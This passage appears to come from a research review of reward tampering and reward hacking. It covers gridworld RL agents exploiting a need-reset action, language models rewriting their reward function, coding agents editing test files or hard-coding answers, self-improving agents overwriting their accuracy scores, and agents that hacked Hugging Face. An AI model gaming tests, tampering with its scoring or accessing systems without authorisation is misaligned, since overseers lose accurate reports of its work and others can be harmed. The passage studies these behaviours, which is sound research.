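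A rough calculation is also consistent with the effect of the penalty's size. At a penalty of 0.1 per press, an agent that presses at random on one step in seven loses a discounted total of about 1.4 per episode, which is more than the cap. At 0.01 it loses about 0.14, so acting at random still reduces its return only slightly.

Metoyer wrote the predictions down before training and reports that 9 of the 23 hypotheses failed, but the evidence has clear limits. The theoretical section, apart from the value iteration, came after all the experiments. It shows that solving is optimal for an agent that sees the whole layout, whereas the trained agents saw only a 7-by-7 patch. Metoyer also used essentially one configuration of PPO. One of its settings rewards the agent for keeping its choices random, and the collapse might depend on that setting.

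PPO departed from the optimal policy in another way when there was no tampering action. Some agents in DoorKey repeatedly picked up and dropped the key. This is gaming, because it uses the reward function as written. No agent looped like this when the needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 18 of 20 did at 1/30. The loop is a poor way to earn the added reward. In similar runs at 1/20, the looping agents received negative added reward, about −1.5 to −1.3 per episode, because their other two needs stayed near the maximum.

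In the dispute over reward, these results support Turner's claim that the optimal policy is a poor guide to what training produces, but they don't support the hope that learners are safer than optimal agents. A tampering opportunity worth 0.012 to the optimal agent was enough to stop the learner from doing the task at all.

### A reward function chosen by search

A designer might hope to avoid such failures by choosing a reward function based on the results it produces. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tried this with a family of similar rewards based on four events: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing a door or opening a box. Each event has three parameters: its weight, how strongly it relieves a need, and how quickly that need returns. Twelve numbers therefore define a reward function. An evolutionary search and a random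 search each tested 120 candidates by training agents on two gridworld tasks.

The reward function that came out of the evolutionary search helped on a third task that had played no part in the search. Averaged over training, agents using it succeeded in 46 per cent of episodes on that task, compared with 0.4 per cent for agents trained on the task reward alone. (A reward with events designed by hand for this kind of task did better still, at 77 per cent.)

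Metoyer then trained new agents with the same reward function on DoorKey-8x8, with and without a free action that reset the needs. The average success rate during training was 83 per cent without the action and 14 per cent with it. All 20 runs without the action solved the task, compared with 4 of the 20 runs with it. Agents trained on the task reward alone averaged 29 per cent, though with different random seeds. Before running the test, Metoyer had published a prediction that the success rate would collapse, reasoning that a reset at the start of an episode would yield 0.64.

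As in the earlier experiment, the agents did not press especially often. Towards the end of training they pressed on 8 per cent of steps, below chance, and collected nearly all of the 0.64 available. The search had never included the reset action, so it could not favour reward functions that resist that action. Metoyer recommends including foreseeable exploits in the environments used for selection, but this does not cover exploits that nobody anticipates.

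### Tampering and reward hacking in language models

Unlike these gridworld agents, language models are trained on text about tests, scoring programs and ways to cheat them, so they can produce a tampering strategy without first finding it by chance. Behaviour learned on one task also transfers to others more readily in language models than in small networks. However, most published measurements cover reward hacking in general, and only a few isolate tampering.

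In the best-known experiment on tampering, by Denison and colleagues (2024), models trained on gameable tasks later rewrote their own reward function in under 1 per cent of trials. Turner thinks this supports his view, because the rate was low even though the training had led the models towards tampering. But the result also shows that learned gaming can extend to tampering, which is the kind of generalisation that his opponents' argument requires.

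Anthropic researchers reported a related effect in November 2025, using coding tasks from the company's production training. They first fine-tuned a model on synthetic documents about reward hacking, so that it did not have to discover the hacks itself, and then trained it by reinforcement learning. When it began to hack successfully in more than 2 per cent of episodes, its scores for misaligned behaviour rose on all six evaluations. The study measured reward hacking and its effect on the model's other behaviour, not how often the model tampers with its reward.

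Hacking seems to spread from one problem to another more readily in some models than in others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Reinforcement learning on these problems produced less hacking than the researchers had expected. They suspect that hacking tends not to spread between problems in Qwen 3 models. In separate fine-tuning experiments, it spread much more readily in the GPT-OSS models.

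Coding tasks can allow both gaming and tampering. A model that writes the expected test answers directly into its program is gaming, since the tests run as intended and the program passes them. Editing the test files is tampering, because those files help determine the model's score. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) is a benchmark where both are easy. It measures hacking with tests hidden from the agent, a language model judge, and a check for edited test files. Only the check for edited files isolates tampering. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added little.

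The newest comparison across companies comes from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It includes 25 scenarios for reward hacking. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives these rates:

| Model | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 per cent |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 per cent |
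| SpaceXAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9 per cent |
| Google DeepMind Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 per cent |

The tracker counts a model as hacking when it exploits gaps in the evaluation to score well without doing the task. The hacking rate therefore doesn't measure how often the model interfered with the scoring itself. Gray Swan pays for its own public evaluations, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, whereas most public data on model safety comes from the developers.

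All these models were trained with rewards for high scores, yet their hacking rates differ by a factor of almost eighty, which is hard to reconcile with any simple prediction from optimality. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) claims that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways. That can be true even if some of the most capable models hack rarely, and sophisticated hacks are also harder to detect in an evaluation.

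Tampering in the stricter sense appears in a study of self-improving agents. These programs are built around a language model and repeatedly rewrite their own harness, the code that runs the model, scores its answers and keeps the records. After each change, the system tests the new version and decides whether to keep it. A version that overwrites its accuracy score with 100 per cent can be kept even if no part of the system wants reward.

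Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, had a language model look for such edits in the public records of five systems. The share of iterations with at least one flagged edit ranged from 18 per cent in AFlow to 85 per cent in ADAS. In two systems that ran for 80 to 100 iterations, flagged edits from the first ten iterations were still present at the end. The best final agents contained an average of 5.2 flagged edits in one of these two systems and 3.5 in the other.

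These rates are rough. When Wang and colleagues tested the auditor on planted edits, it found 75 per cent of the tampering ones and wrongly flagged 6.3 per cent of the harmless ones. If it wrongly flagged ordinary edits independently at the same rate, a change made up of ten harmless edits would have a 48 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. The rate is probably lower for ordinary edits, because the planted harmless edits were in the same places as the tampering ones and appeared to serve the same purpose. The definition also covers more than reward tampering, including missing records and unauthorised access to data, and it applies regardless of the model's intent or whether the edit raised the score.

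We can't tell from these figures why a model did what it did. Investigators can sometimes say something about motives. After OpenAI agents hacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their evaluation was scored. An agent might want to know how a scorer works because it wants reward, but also because it wants to pass the test or to do well at what it takes to be its task.

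Turner has proposed a stricter test of his own prediction. He would count it as false if a system trained with ordinary reinforcement learning chose a higher reward signal over completing the task more than 70 per cent of the time, across a variety of tasks. The system must not have been given instructions or demonstrations to make it maximise reward, and it must act on the signal itself, for example by altering stored values or deceiving whoever assigns the reward. Hard-coding test answers in every episode would not meet this standard, but editing the test files in every episode might, provided the model would still edit them when it could have passed the tests honestly.
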